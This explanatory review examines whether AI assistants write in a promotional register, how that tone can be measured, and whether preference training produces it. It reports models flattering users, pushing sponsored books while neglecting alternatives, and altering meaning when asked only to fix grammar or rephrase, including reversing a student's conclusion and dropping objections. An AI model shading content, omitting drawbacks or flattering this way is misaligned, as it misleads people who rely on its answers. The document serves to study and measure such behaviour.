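# Promotional Tone in AI Assistants' Answers and Its Effect on Readers' Judgement

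## What is a promotional register, and what would make it manipulative?

A promotional register is a way of writing typical of advertising, with superlatives, enthusiasm, confident praise and little mention of drawbacks. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often write this way about products, plans and ideas, even when nobody has asked for a sales pitch. This matters more as people consult these systems about real choices. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites figures of 30 to 45% for the share of US consumers who already use generative AI to research and compare products.

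Wikipedia's volunteer editors have seen this tone often enough to include it in their guide to spotting machine-written text. *LLM writing is shallow and superficial* (2025) reproduces the guide's watch list for promotional language, which includes "breathtaking", "must-visit" and "nestled". The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* quotes a passage that credits the Algerian city of Douéra with "coastal charm" and calls it a "dynamic hub of activity and culture", although nobody was trying to sell the city. Because the guide is a collection of examples, it shows that the tone appears unasked but not how often.

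Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, takes the definition of a register from the linguists Biber and Conrad: a variety of language that goes with a particular situation and purpose. Its features serve that purpose. Recipes use bare commands because the cook is busy, and advertisements use superlatives to sell products. A style, by contrast, is the habit of a person or a period; *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) gives Shakespeare's as its example. If the assistants' tone were only a style, it would be a matter of taste. As a register, it brings sales techniques into a situation with no seller, which raises the question of whether they still persuade readers there. Registers also blend into one another, so an answer can be more or less promotional.

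### One answer, written three ways

Suppose somebody asks an assistant about a particular cordless vacuum cleaner. (The machine and its figures are invented.) A plain answer might run:

> It weighs 2.6 kg and runs for 40 minutes on a charge. It picks up dust and crumbs well from hard floors but leaves some pet hair behind on thick carpet. The bin holds half a litre, so you'll probably need to empty it after most cleans. It costs £180, and you can replace the battery yourself.

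Here is a promotional answer with the same facts in the same order:

> At a featherlight 2.6 kg, and with an impressive 40 minutes on a charge, it's a joy to use! It picks up dust and crumbs beautifully from hard floors. On thick carpet it leaves some pet hair behind. The handy half-litre bin just needs emptying after most cleans. At only £180, with a battery you can replace yourself, it's clearly a fantastic choice for your home.

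| Words | Marker | Effect on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "featherlight", "impressive", "handy" | Praising adjective | The figure stays, and a verdict on it comes attached |
| "a joy to use", "a fantastic choice" | Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery | Adds approval that nobody could check |
| "beautifully" in place of "well" | Intensifier | Raises the grade without new evidence |
| "clearly" | Booster, a word that raises certainty | Presents a judgement as settled |
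| "just", "only" | Minimiser | Shrinks a chore or a price |
| The exclamation mark, "for your home" | Enthusiasm and personal address | Adds warmth |

A superlative such as "the lightest in its class" is deliberately left out because it is a checkable claim, and adding it would mean the two answers no longer contained the same facts.

Other markers are rhythmic. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the Wikipedia guide's criticism of dashes that mimic "punched up" sales-like writing by overemphasising clauses and parallelisms. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) is about a figure of speech in which a writer corrects a word to a stronger one, as in "good, indeed excellent". The pattern suits copywriting and landing pages (the web pages that open when people click on an advertisement).

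The plain and promotional answers are a fact-matched pair. They state the same facts in different tones, which helps a researcher isolate the effect of wording. The match is never perfect. For example, "featherlight" suggests that rival machines weigh more, which the plain answer does not. Any experiment that uses such pairs therefore cannot fully separate the effect of tone from the effect of these implied claims.

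Now take the plain answer and delete the drawbacks:

> It weighs 2.6 kg and runs for 40 minutes on a charge. It picks up dust and crumbs well from hard floors. It costs £180, and you can replace the battery yourself.

Every sentence is true, the tone is as flat as before, and a filter for promotional words would find nothing. Yet someone with thick carpets and a long-haired dog would do better with the gushing answer, because it mentions the pet hair.

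The register has two parts. Promotional wording changes how a claim is phrased but not the facts, while one-sided selection changes which facts and drawbacks the reader sees. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction between framing, as when a doctor gives survival rates instead of mortality rates from the same data, and cherry-picking, which means leaving out relevant information. Advertisements usually do both, and an assistant's answer can too. If a study compares an enthusiastic answer with a sober one and the facts also differ, the study can't show whether the wording or the omissions influenced readers.

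### Flattery and sales instructions

The promotional answer above praises a vacuum cleaner, whereas "What a smart question" would praise the person asking. That is a form of sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours. A model can go along with a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 without also telling them "You are fantastic", and vice versa.

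Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, divide praise of the user by its target: the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). They count praise as excessive when it exceeds both the quality of the user's contribution and the ability one would expect of that user. By this measure, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses contained excessive praise, compared with 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Sonnet's rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning but 0.3% on chemistry. These figures don't measure how often responses are promotional, because they count only praise of users and leave out praise of products.

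Promotional wording and outcome praise overlap when people ask about their own work, which is common. If someone asks about their business plan, "this is a compelling plan" is both. The two are easier to separate in evidence from purchases, because shoppers rarely built the product themselves.

An answer may also sound promotional because somebody asked for that tone. Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models distinguishes users, who type into the conversation, from operators, the companies and individuals who build products on the model. Operators usually give their instructions in a system prompt, text that the model receives before the conversation starts. They may change the model's default behaviour within Anthropic's rules, and Claude is meant to assume that the user may not be able to see the operator's instructions. A shop's chatbot that gushes over the shop's brand may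 be following such instructions. The default tone, meaning any enthusiasm that remains when no operator has asked for it, is harder to explain.

Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book, most with help from one of five models, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Models instructed to push the sponsored books used superlatives and emotional language for them 96 percentage points more often than for the other books. They attached caveats to the other books more often than to the sponsored ones (by 55 points), and more often gave them flat, perfunctory descriptions (by 42 points). Salvi and colleagues compare this to "selective neglect". So the sales instruction changed both the wording and how much readers learned about the alternatives.

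Without the instruction, the language for sponsored and unsponsored books was practically the same on all seven linguistic measures. The measures only compare the two groups, so a model that praised every book lavishly would also show no difference. That arm of the experiment also called for neutral language based on the books' original descriptions. The result is good evidence that models don't favour sponsored books without being instructed to, but it is little help in judging whether their default tone is neutral.

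### How preference training works

When nobody has asked for a promotional tone, preference training is usually the suspected cause. A language model first learns to continue text by practising on an enormous quantity of it. Its developers then have it write two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. They use a large number of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the assistant so that answers the reward model scores highly become more likely. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters even slightly prefer enthusiastic answers, the reward model will tend to score those answers higher, and the tuning can make the assistant more enthusiastic than any single rater would have wanted. Something similar seems to happen with agreement.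 *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues in which answers that matched a user's stated view often earned higher ratings, and in which optimising for those ratings could make answers less truthful.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A promotional tone can be innocent, since a friend who loves a vacuum cleaner will also call it fantastic. Calling the tone manipulative is a stronger charge, so the term needs a definition.

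Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them. The definition of persuasion is a good working one, but the definition of manipulation is too narrow here, because a promotional answer might affect a reader's judgement without obviously deceiving anyone.

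El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation more broadly. They distinguish it from rational persuasion, though both are likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, whereas manipulation works by "exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics [mental shortcuts] or misrepresenting information" in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. Manipulation under this definition can involve outright lies but doesn't have to. Soft manipulation is a name for the mildest form, which works by lowering a person's scrutiny without threats or outright lies.

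El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A buyer may be delighted with a vacuum cleaner that is exactly right for them. But if the answer persuaded them by dulling their judgement, the process was still harmful, and the next answer may persuade them to buy a bad product.

Of the two altered answers, the one without drawbacks is easier to call manipulative under this definition. It can misrepresent the machine by omission, and readers can't consider drawbacks they aren't told about. The promotional answer withholds nothing, so it would be manipulative only if its wording took advantage of a mental shortcut and made readers less likely to weigh the sentence about pet hair. That might be true, but nobody can tell from the text alone. Readers could also ignore a remark like "a fantastic choice" because they can't check it.

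Wording can matter even when the facts stay fixed. El-Sayed and colleagues note that sound arguments in a register the audience can't understand would not count as rational persuasion. They also admit that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. Most answers about purchases will be mixed in this way, so it makes more sense to judge particular features of an answer than the answer as a whole.

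*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, makes the test more precise. It says that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny. The definition also includes the word "deliberately", and whether a tone that nobody intended can qualify is a separate dispute.

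### From training to a decision

The full criticism of AI assistants' tone is that training makes them sound like salespeople and that this changes people's choices. It depends on four separate claims.

1. **Preference training produces the tone.** There is at least one rival explanation. *Artificial Epanorthosis* points out that much of the web text models learn from is copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages, so a model could pick up the manner before any rater sees an answer. Both causes could be at work.
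2. **The tone shares techniques with advertising.** A few shared adjectives would be weak evidence. The claim needs the devices that advertisers use to influence buyers, and it needs them in answers that no operator has steered.
3. **Those techniques lower scrutiny.** Readers of the promotional answer would have to check less, or give the pet hair less thought, than readers of the plain one. The effect could run the other way, since people who recognise a pitch often put their guard up.
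4. **Lower scrutiny changes decisions.** The dog owner has to buy the wrong vacuum cleaner. If the price had already settled the matter, careless reading changes nothing.

The pathway holds only if all four claims are true. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be about 41% sure of the whole pathway. The first claim is slightly different, because a tone that came from web text would affect readers just as much as one that came from raters, but it would need a different remedy.

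The number of promotional markers in an answer may not show how much harm it does. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, Akbulut and colleagues recorded how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues and how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of the effect. Their model had a covert goal in every conversation, which an assistant answering a question about vacuum cleaners normally lacks, so the result doesn't transfer directly. It does mean that the effect on readers has to be measured separately and can't be inferred from the text alone.

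Simon reports a study in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive. Shopping is very different from political argument, but if facts account for much of the persuasion there too, the choice of which facts to include may matter more, and deserve more suspicion, than the adjectives around them.

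## How can the tone be measured, and what have the measurements found?

Some Wikipedia editors, who work to remove promotional language from articles, have noticed it in language models' writing. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models in their editing. One had noticed that the models favour phrases such as "it's one of the best" and produce "puffery peacock terms", especially when they write from scratch. (Peacock terms are Wikipedia's name for words that promote a subject without giving any information about it.) Another found the models' text more positive overall and made it neutral before publishing. A less experienced editor had faced criticism for "promotional and essay-like articles".

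These editors recognise the tone, but 16 people's recollections, mostly of ChatGPT, can't show how common it is. The editors were also comparing the drafts with an encyclopaedia's house style, which is stricter than anything a shopper expects. To measure the tone, researchers have to decide what to count.

### Word lists

The simplest way to measure promotional tone is to choose a list of words in advance, count how often they appear and divide by the length of the text. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) did this in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, using 139 hype terms, including "innovative", "robust" and "outstanding", on the abstracts of 17 million academic papers from 2000 to 2024. Their frequency rose gradually from 2000 and faster from 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out.

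To connect the rise in hype with AI, the researchers had to infer which abstracts a model had helped to write, because nobody had recorded it. They used a second list, the 300 words most over-represented in AI-written abstracts compared with human ones. In the four scientific fields they compared, the quarter of abstracts with the strongest AI signal contained about 30% more hype than the quarter with the weakest.

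The 30% is hard to interpret because the two lists partly measure the same habit. "Groundbreaking", "showcases" and "prowess" are among the ten words most typical of AI, and all three are promotional. An abstract full of them will probably also contain "innovative" and "outstanding", whoever wrote it. Scientists had also been using more hype words for years before 2023, so anyone who compared AI text from 2024 with human text from 2005 would blame the models for an increase that began without them. And because the hype list includes "first" and "key", a crude count could treat "we first weighed the mice" as hype.

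Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared how people and models revised the same texts. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They counted emotional words with the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment.

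The students' own revisions typically changed each category of words by less than 5%. In the models' revisions, positive words rose by 37 to 54%, words associated with trust by 17 to 53%, and negative words by 24 to 38%. The ratio of positive to negative words rose by between 0 and 24%, depending on which positive and negative figures come from the same model. This is strong evidence that models make writing more emotional, but much weaker evidence that they make it more upbeat.

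Two of the edits are more revealing than the totals. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. The researchers asked Claude Haiku only to correct the grammar, but it reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". In another essay, GPT-5 mini kept all four of the student's arguments for the cars but reduced four objections to an admission that the technology is "imperfect". Counting emotional words would barely detect this kind of one-sided selection.

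Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a more elaborate word counter that is popular with psychologists. It sorts words into more than 90 categories and combines some of them into summary scores, including one for analytical thinking. The models' versions of the essays had higher analytical scores than the students' versions, so the same edits made the essays' language both more emotional and more analytical. Because LIWC only counts words, a higher analytical score doesn't mean that an essay is better argued.

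Lists of boosters and hedges work the same way but measure certainty. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) show how much these counts depend on a model's instructions. They took 1,500 persuasive texts written by people, from news articles, diplomats' posts and Reddit debates, and had four models produce matching versions. For each of 196 linguistic features, they calculated paired Cohen's d, which is the average difference between the AI and human versions divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

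When asked for a stronger persuasive effect, the models used more comparative and superlative adverbs than the people had. Because the prompt called for persuasion, this is weak evidence about the models' unprompted tone. When asked for subtler persuasion, the models used "might" more often. This is a problem for anyone who measures tone with a list of hedges, because hedges normally count as a sign of caution and here they helped to disguise the persuasion.

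Word lists also go out of date. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research which found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in conversational podcasts, where people are unlikely to be reading a model's script. Speakers may have picked the words up from AI, but Tom Juzek, a linguist at Florida State University, told the institute that "causality is really hard to show" and that ordinary language change could also explain the rise. Either way, a list that separated human from AI writing well in 2023 will do so less well as the two vocabularies mix.

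### Register analysis

Register analysis depends less on fashionable vocabulary. The linguist Douglas Biber's 1988 version counts 67 features, such as past tenses, pronouns and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, like "improvement"). It then uses factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds features that rise and fall together, to reduce them to six dimensions. The first runs from involved language, like conversation, to informational language, like a report. Biber called the fourth "overt expression of persuasion", a name that suggests it would be well suited to detecting promotional tone.

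Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied this method to 16 models. They gave each model the first 500 words of a contemporary British text, asked it to carry on in the same style, and compared the result with the real continuation. People's style also drifts in the course of a text, so they scaled the difference by that natural drift:

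b = mean(human continuation − model continuation) ÷ SE(second human part − first human part)

Here b is a model's score on one dimension, and SE is a standard error that reflects how much the human drift would vary between samples. A score near zero means the model's continuation was, on average, close to the human one.

Most models made the texts more informational and more explicit about what they were referring to. Milička and colleagues report no common shift on the persuasion dimension. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, used the same 67 features on seven downloadable models. They found that human texts tended to be more persuasive than the models' texts in how-to articles and fiction.

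This result is only weak evidence against the claim that assistants sound like salespeople, because Biber's fourth dimension is a poor test of that claim. It counts infinitives, "if" clauses, modal verbs such as "should", "must" and "will", and verbs such as "urge" and "propose", which are typical of somebody arguing for a course of action. The gushing answer about the vacuum cleaner contains hardly any of them, because it praises the machine without urging anyone to do anything. Models argue less openly than people in some registers, but they could still be more promotional.

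Milička and colleagues give an example of what the dimension can miss. A memoirist writes about having used the word "hope" as a kind of apology in advance. GPT-4.5 continues the passage by describing real hope as "brave, grounding, life-giving". The researchers note that its continuation uses many descriptive adjectives. A version of Llama stayed close to the memoirist's voice.

Individual features are more useful here than the dimensions. In nearly every comparison, Nieth and colleagues found more attributive adjectives (those that stand before a noun, like "handy" in "handy bin") in the models' texts than in the human ones. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' general revisions raised the use of adjectives by 57 to 90%. One would expect more adjectives in promotional writing, but also in writing that is merely more descriptive, since "grey" in "grey bin" counts as much as "handy".

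*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison using 500-word continuations of human texts. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises the results for instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, often including preference training. These models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. A participial clause makes it easy to attach a judgement to a fact, as in "It weighs 2.6 kg, making it perfect for busy families", though many such clauses contain no judgement. The journal version of *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models differ more from human writing than do base models, which have only been trained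 to continue text.

Results depend heavily on which human texts are used for comparison. Nieth and colleagues took 600 texts from each of five registers, all written before ChatGPT's release to keep AI writing out of the human sample. They described the situation to each model (an online forum for short stories, for instance) and had it write a text. They then measured the distance between the human and AI collections using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero only when the features have the same distribution in both.

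Two human samples from the same register were almost always within about 0.0025 of each other on the squared version of this measure, and every model was further than that from the human samples. Qwen models came closest in conversation, fiction and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in academic introductions and how-to articles. A result from one register is therefore weak evidence about another, and none of the five registers was advice about what to buy.

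A model's style also depends on the instructions it is given. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long instructions that ChatGPT was using in 2023, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with a short prompt. Testing a model without a product's instructions may therefore not show how the product writes.

### Tone classifiers

A classifier learns from texts that people have already labelled, so it can take some account of context. Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026), in *Beyond the "Feeling" of AI*, used one called GoEmotions, which learned from 58,000 Reddit comments and scores each sentence on 28 categories. They gave 12 models the openings of 8,290 human texts in six registers and compared what the models wrote next with what the people had written. These are some of their results for academic writing:

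| Writer | Approval | Disapproval | Admiration | Optimism | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human academics | 8.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0.4% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 16.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 21.5% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 20.1% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 73.0% |

In academic writing, GPT-4o expressed nearly four times as much approval as the academics and less than half as much disapproval. This is the clearest sign of a promotional tone in any of these comparisons. Convention demands restraint in academic writing, yet the gap there was much wider than across all six registers, where GPT-4o's approval and admiration were about twice the human level.

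The tone also varies between models. GPT-5 Mini showed about half as much approval as GPT-4o, and slightly less admiration than the academics. All of these models are older than the assistants in use in late 2026, which may well score differently.

GoEmotions handles hedges poorly. It scored a human academic's sentence hedged with "at least" and "usually" as 97% neutral. It also put a modest human claim that something "may, in turn, have a positive impact" in the same approval category as a GPT-4o sentence about "empowering us" to solve the challenges of our time. Mansfield and colleagues point out this problem themselves. The percentages show how often approval occurs, but readers have to look at the sentences to judge how gushing it is.

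Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, found no positivity bias at all. They asked models to improve argumentative texts and looked most closely at Llama 3.1. Counting any change of more than 20% in a text's sentiment score as a shift, they found that 46% of its rewrites became more negative and 27% more positive. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average fell from 0.13 to 0.11, a small move towards neutral. (Very short German texts were an exception and became much more positive.)

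The median change in sentiment score was −15%, but the average was +629%, because a text that starts with a score near zero can show a very large percentage increase after a slight edit. The average alone would wrongly suggest that scores usually rose.

Huber and Niklaus included the same student essays about self-driving cars that Abdulhai and colleagues used, so the texts alone can't explain the disagreement. The studies used different models and prompts, which may explain some of it, but they also used different measures. Abdulhai and colleagues counted positive and negative words separately, and both rose. A sentiment score offsets one against the other, so it can stay the same even when a text gains many of both. Neither study alone settles whether models make text more positive.

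### Models and people as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models to rate texts. A model can assess features that no word list covers, such as whether an essay takes a side. Huber and Niklaus had models rate the persuasiveness of each argument before and after rewriting. The scores rose in almost every case, even though the sentiment of the English texts became slightly less positive. However, a model may give a text high marks because it is written the way models write.

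They therefore had two people compare a sample of originals and rewrites without knowing which was which. On average, the reviewers preferred the rewrite 79% of the time, and they agreed with each other on about 66% of the texts. Chance would produce about the same agreement. If each reviewer picked the rewrite 79% of the time at random, both would pick it in 62% of cases and both would reject it in 4%, so they would agree on about 67%. Both reviewers generally preferred the rewrites, but there is no sign that they agreed about which rewrites were better than the originals.

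In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), twenty researchers in language technology compared 200 passages from papers in their own field with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. Two people rated each pair. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average preference for the polished version was 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement. For trustworthiness it was only 0.08, which chance could explain, so the raters noticed the extra excitement but didn't clearly trust the text more. In interviews afterwards, five of them said they had found the ratings other than clarity difficult because the questions were so subjective.

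Labels for specific persuasion techniques should be easier to agree on than an overall impression. A widely used collection of news articles from the 2023 SemEval research competition has such labels for each paragraph. Modzelewski and colleagues reduced these labels to persuasive or not persuasive, and tested whether four models could tell the difference. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are persuasive with the share of persuasive texts that are flagged. A perfect score is 1.

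On the news texts, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.74 on persuasion written by people, 0.81 on persuasion that models had rewritten for a stronger effect, and 0.40 on persuasion that models had rewritten to be subtle. The other three models also did worse on subtle persuasion, although the drop was sometimes small. A model used as a judge is therefore likely to catch an obvious sales pitch and miss a subtle one, and the subtle one may be the bigger problem for readers.

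The DarkBench benchmark, by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), tests chatbots for a broader set of behaviours called dark patterns, a term from web design for tricks that steer users against their own interests. Its 660 prompts cover six categories: brand bias, user retention, sycophancy, anthropomorphism, harmful generation and sneaking, which means changing the meaning of a text while supposedly just rephrasing or summarising it. Other language models graded the conversations and found dark patterns in 48% of them across the 14 models tested. The rate ranged from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking.

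Brand bias is the DarkBench category nearest to a promotional tone, but it covers only favouritism towards the developer's own products, so a chatbot that enthusiastically praised every vacuum cleaner on the market would pass. DarkBench's results on sneaking are more useful here because they suggest that models often change the content when they should change only the wording.

### When the praise is deserved

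Positive wording is sometimes deserved, which complicates every one of these measures. Suppose an assistant recommends only excellent vacuum cleaners. Its answers will rightly be full of positive words, while a magazine that reviews every machine on the market, including the terrible ones, will use fewer of them. If researchers compared the two, the assistant would look promotional only because it had chosen better products. The opposite error is also possible, since an assistant that describes a terrible machine in polite, neutral language will score as balanced.

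Fact-matched pairs rule out product quality as the reason one answer scores higher for enthusiasm, because both answers describe the same machine. Choosing human text from the same genre leaves that explanation open, because the products still differ.

An easy way to make such pairs is to have a model rewrite existing answers in a different tone. But a rewrite also fixes typos, shortens sentences and changes the layout, and any of these changes might affect how people rate the answer. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) designed a protocol called RATE to deal with this problem. They wanted to know which qualities of an answer affect reward models' scores, but the method works for any score, including a reader's rating.

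The trick is to rewrite each answer twice. Start with a promotional answer x and have a model rewrite it plainly, which gives N(x). Then have the model turn that plain version back into a promotional one, P(N(x)). Compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. Both have been through the model, so its incidental changes should roughly cancel out. For n promotional answers and a score s, the mean difference is:

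D = (1/n) × Σ [ s(P(N(xᵢ))) − s(N(xᵢ)) ]

For answers that start out plain, the order is reversed, and each difference is s(P(xᵢ)) − s(N(P(xᵢ))). An average of the two results, weighted by the number of answers of each kind, estimates the effect of tone across the whole set.

In an invented example, a reader gives the original promotional answer 7.0 out of 10, the plain rewrite 6.2 and the second promotional version 6.7. Comparing the original with the plain rewrite would suggest that the tone adds 0.8 points. RATE compares the two rewrites instead and gives 0.5. The original and the second promotional version have the same tone, so the remaining 0.3 must come from the rewriting itself.

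RATE works only if the incidental changes are about the same in both directions. That is doubtful for promotional tone, because a model that makes an answer more enthusiastic may also drop a drawback. RATE would then attribute the effect of the missing drawback to the wording, which is the mistake it is meant to prevent.

Evidence on how well rewriting preserves content is mixed. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that when three models polished Reddit posts and academic papers, 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, in which Zhivar Sourati and colleagues also found that models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues, however, found large changes in meaning, even when they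 asked only for grammar corrections.

These findings may be less contradictory than they look, because "overall meaning" is a coarse standard. An answer about a vacuum cleaner could lose its only sentence on pet hair and probably still get a high similarity score, since the topic and nearly all the words would be the same.

The safest approach is to list the facts and drawbacks in each version and check them by hand. Modzelewski and colleagues had two trained annotators check 400 generated texts for accuracy, persuasiveness and adherence to the instruction. Both annotators approved 88% of the texts on all three counts, and most of the failures were small factual deviations. In a study of tone, a small deviation could be a missing drawback, so it would be wise to discard the failures before comparing scores.

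### Scoring two short texts

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks two assistants whether to adopt a four-day week after a trial. (The firm and the figures are invented.) The first answer is:

> A four-day week is clearly a brilliant move for your firm. In your three-month trial, sick days fell from 24 to 15, which is truly remarkable. Staff will certainly love the extra day off. Two of your customers complained about slow replies on Fridays, and overtime costs rose by 6%.

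The second is:

> A four-day week would suit your firm. In your three-month trial, sick days fell from 24 to 15. Staff would have an extra day off. Recruitment may become easier, and the office would use less electricity.

| Measure | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 words | 36 words |
| Boosters | 3 ("clearly", "truly", "certainly") | 0 |
| Boosters per 100 words | 6.0 | 0 |
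| Drawbacks mentioned | 2 | 0 |
| Claims with evidence | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The second answer does much better on the booster count but much worse on the other two measures, and the owner who relies on it will be surprised by the complaints and the overtime bill. If a researcher averaged the three measures into one "promotional score", the two answers might come out about equal, and the average would hide these differences.

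Raters have to make some awkward decisions even in this small example. "Brilliant" and "remarkable" are praise, so a list of boosters leaves them out, while a list of hype terms might include them. The fall in sick days counts as a claim with evidence because it comes from the trial, but three months in one small firm is not much evidence. Staff on a four-day week have an extra day off by definition, so some raters would say the claim needs no evidence and score the second answer 1 out of 4. Raters need written rules for such cases and some practice before scoring begins.

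### What a valid test would need

To measure the default tone properly, researchers could write a few hundred fact sheets on products, plans and ideas, some good and some bad, each with a list of known drawbacks. They would give the same sheets and questions to several assistants and to professional advice writers, such as consumer journalists. The writers would have to work without AI so that their answers could serve as a human baseline. Because both groups would be describing the same things, deserved praise would raise their scores equally.

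Raters who didn't know who had written each answer would then score its wording, and a separate group would record which facts and drawbacks it mentioned. Journalists leave things out as well, so the selection score should compare the assistant's omissions with theirs. If the journalists mention 65% of the drawbacks and an assistant mentions 60%, only the difference of five percentage points needs explaining. The researchers should also report how much more the raters agree than they would by chance.

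The plain and promotional answers about the vacuum cleaner provide a simple check on the two scores before they are used. The wording score should differ between the two answers, while the selection score should stay the same. Deleting the drawbacks from the plain answer should then change the selection score but not the wording score. If either score fails this test, it doesn't separate the two parts of the register and can't be used to tell which part a model has learned.

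## Does preference training produce the tone?

Preference training makes an assistant sound promotional only if people favour upbeat answers, a reward model learns that preference, and tuning passes it on to the assistant. Most studies examine only one of these steps. A few experiments compare a model before and after training, but the most striking of them is easy to misread.

### How a small preference grows

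The reward model gives every answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, use this standard version:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, which equals the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning. Two answers with equal scores therefore each win half the time. To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible.

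They then tune the assistant to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. A number called β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. If the tuning fully succeeds, it changes the odds of the assistant giving answer A rather than answer B as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp([r(A) − r(B)] ÷ β)

On Arena's public website, where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The odds are therefore 0.64 ÷ 0.36, or 1.78, and their logarithm is about 0.58. If β is 0.5, for example, tuning would multiply the odds of a very positive answer by exp(0.58 ÷ 0.5), or about 3.2.

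Suppose the assistant was upbeat in 20% of its answers before tuning and neutral in the rest. Its odds of being upbeat were 0.25, and they rise to 0.79, which is a share of 44%. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Upbeat answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 315 | 99% |

More than a third of the votes went to the neutral answers, but with a small β the tuned assistant would rarely give one.

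The example assumes that tone alone causes the preference and that the reward model learns this preference exactly. It also assumes that tuning continues to its optimum, whereas developers often stop earlier. Its assumption that these votes are the training data is plausible, since *Feedback Forensics* (2025) counts data from Chatbot Arena among the popular human feedback datasets. But companies seldom publish what they train on, so the 44% is an illustration and not an estimate for any real assistant.

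### Do people vote for upbeat answers?

To get its win rates, Arena used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. So voters may like expressive answers in general, not only cheerful ones.

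The top level covers answers that are "extremely enthusiastic, excited, highly encouraging, very cheerful", which would include both a gushing description of a vacuum cleaner and "You've got this!" to a nervous student. The 64% therefore includes encouragement and probably some sycophancy as well as promotional tone.

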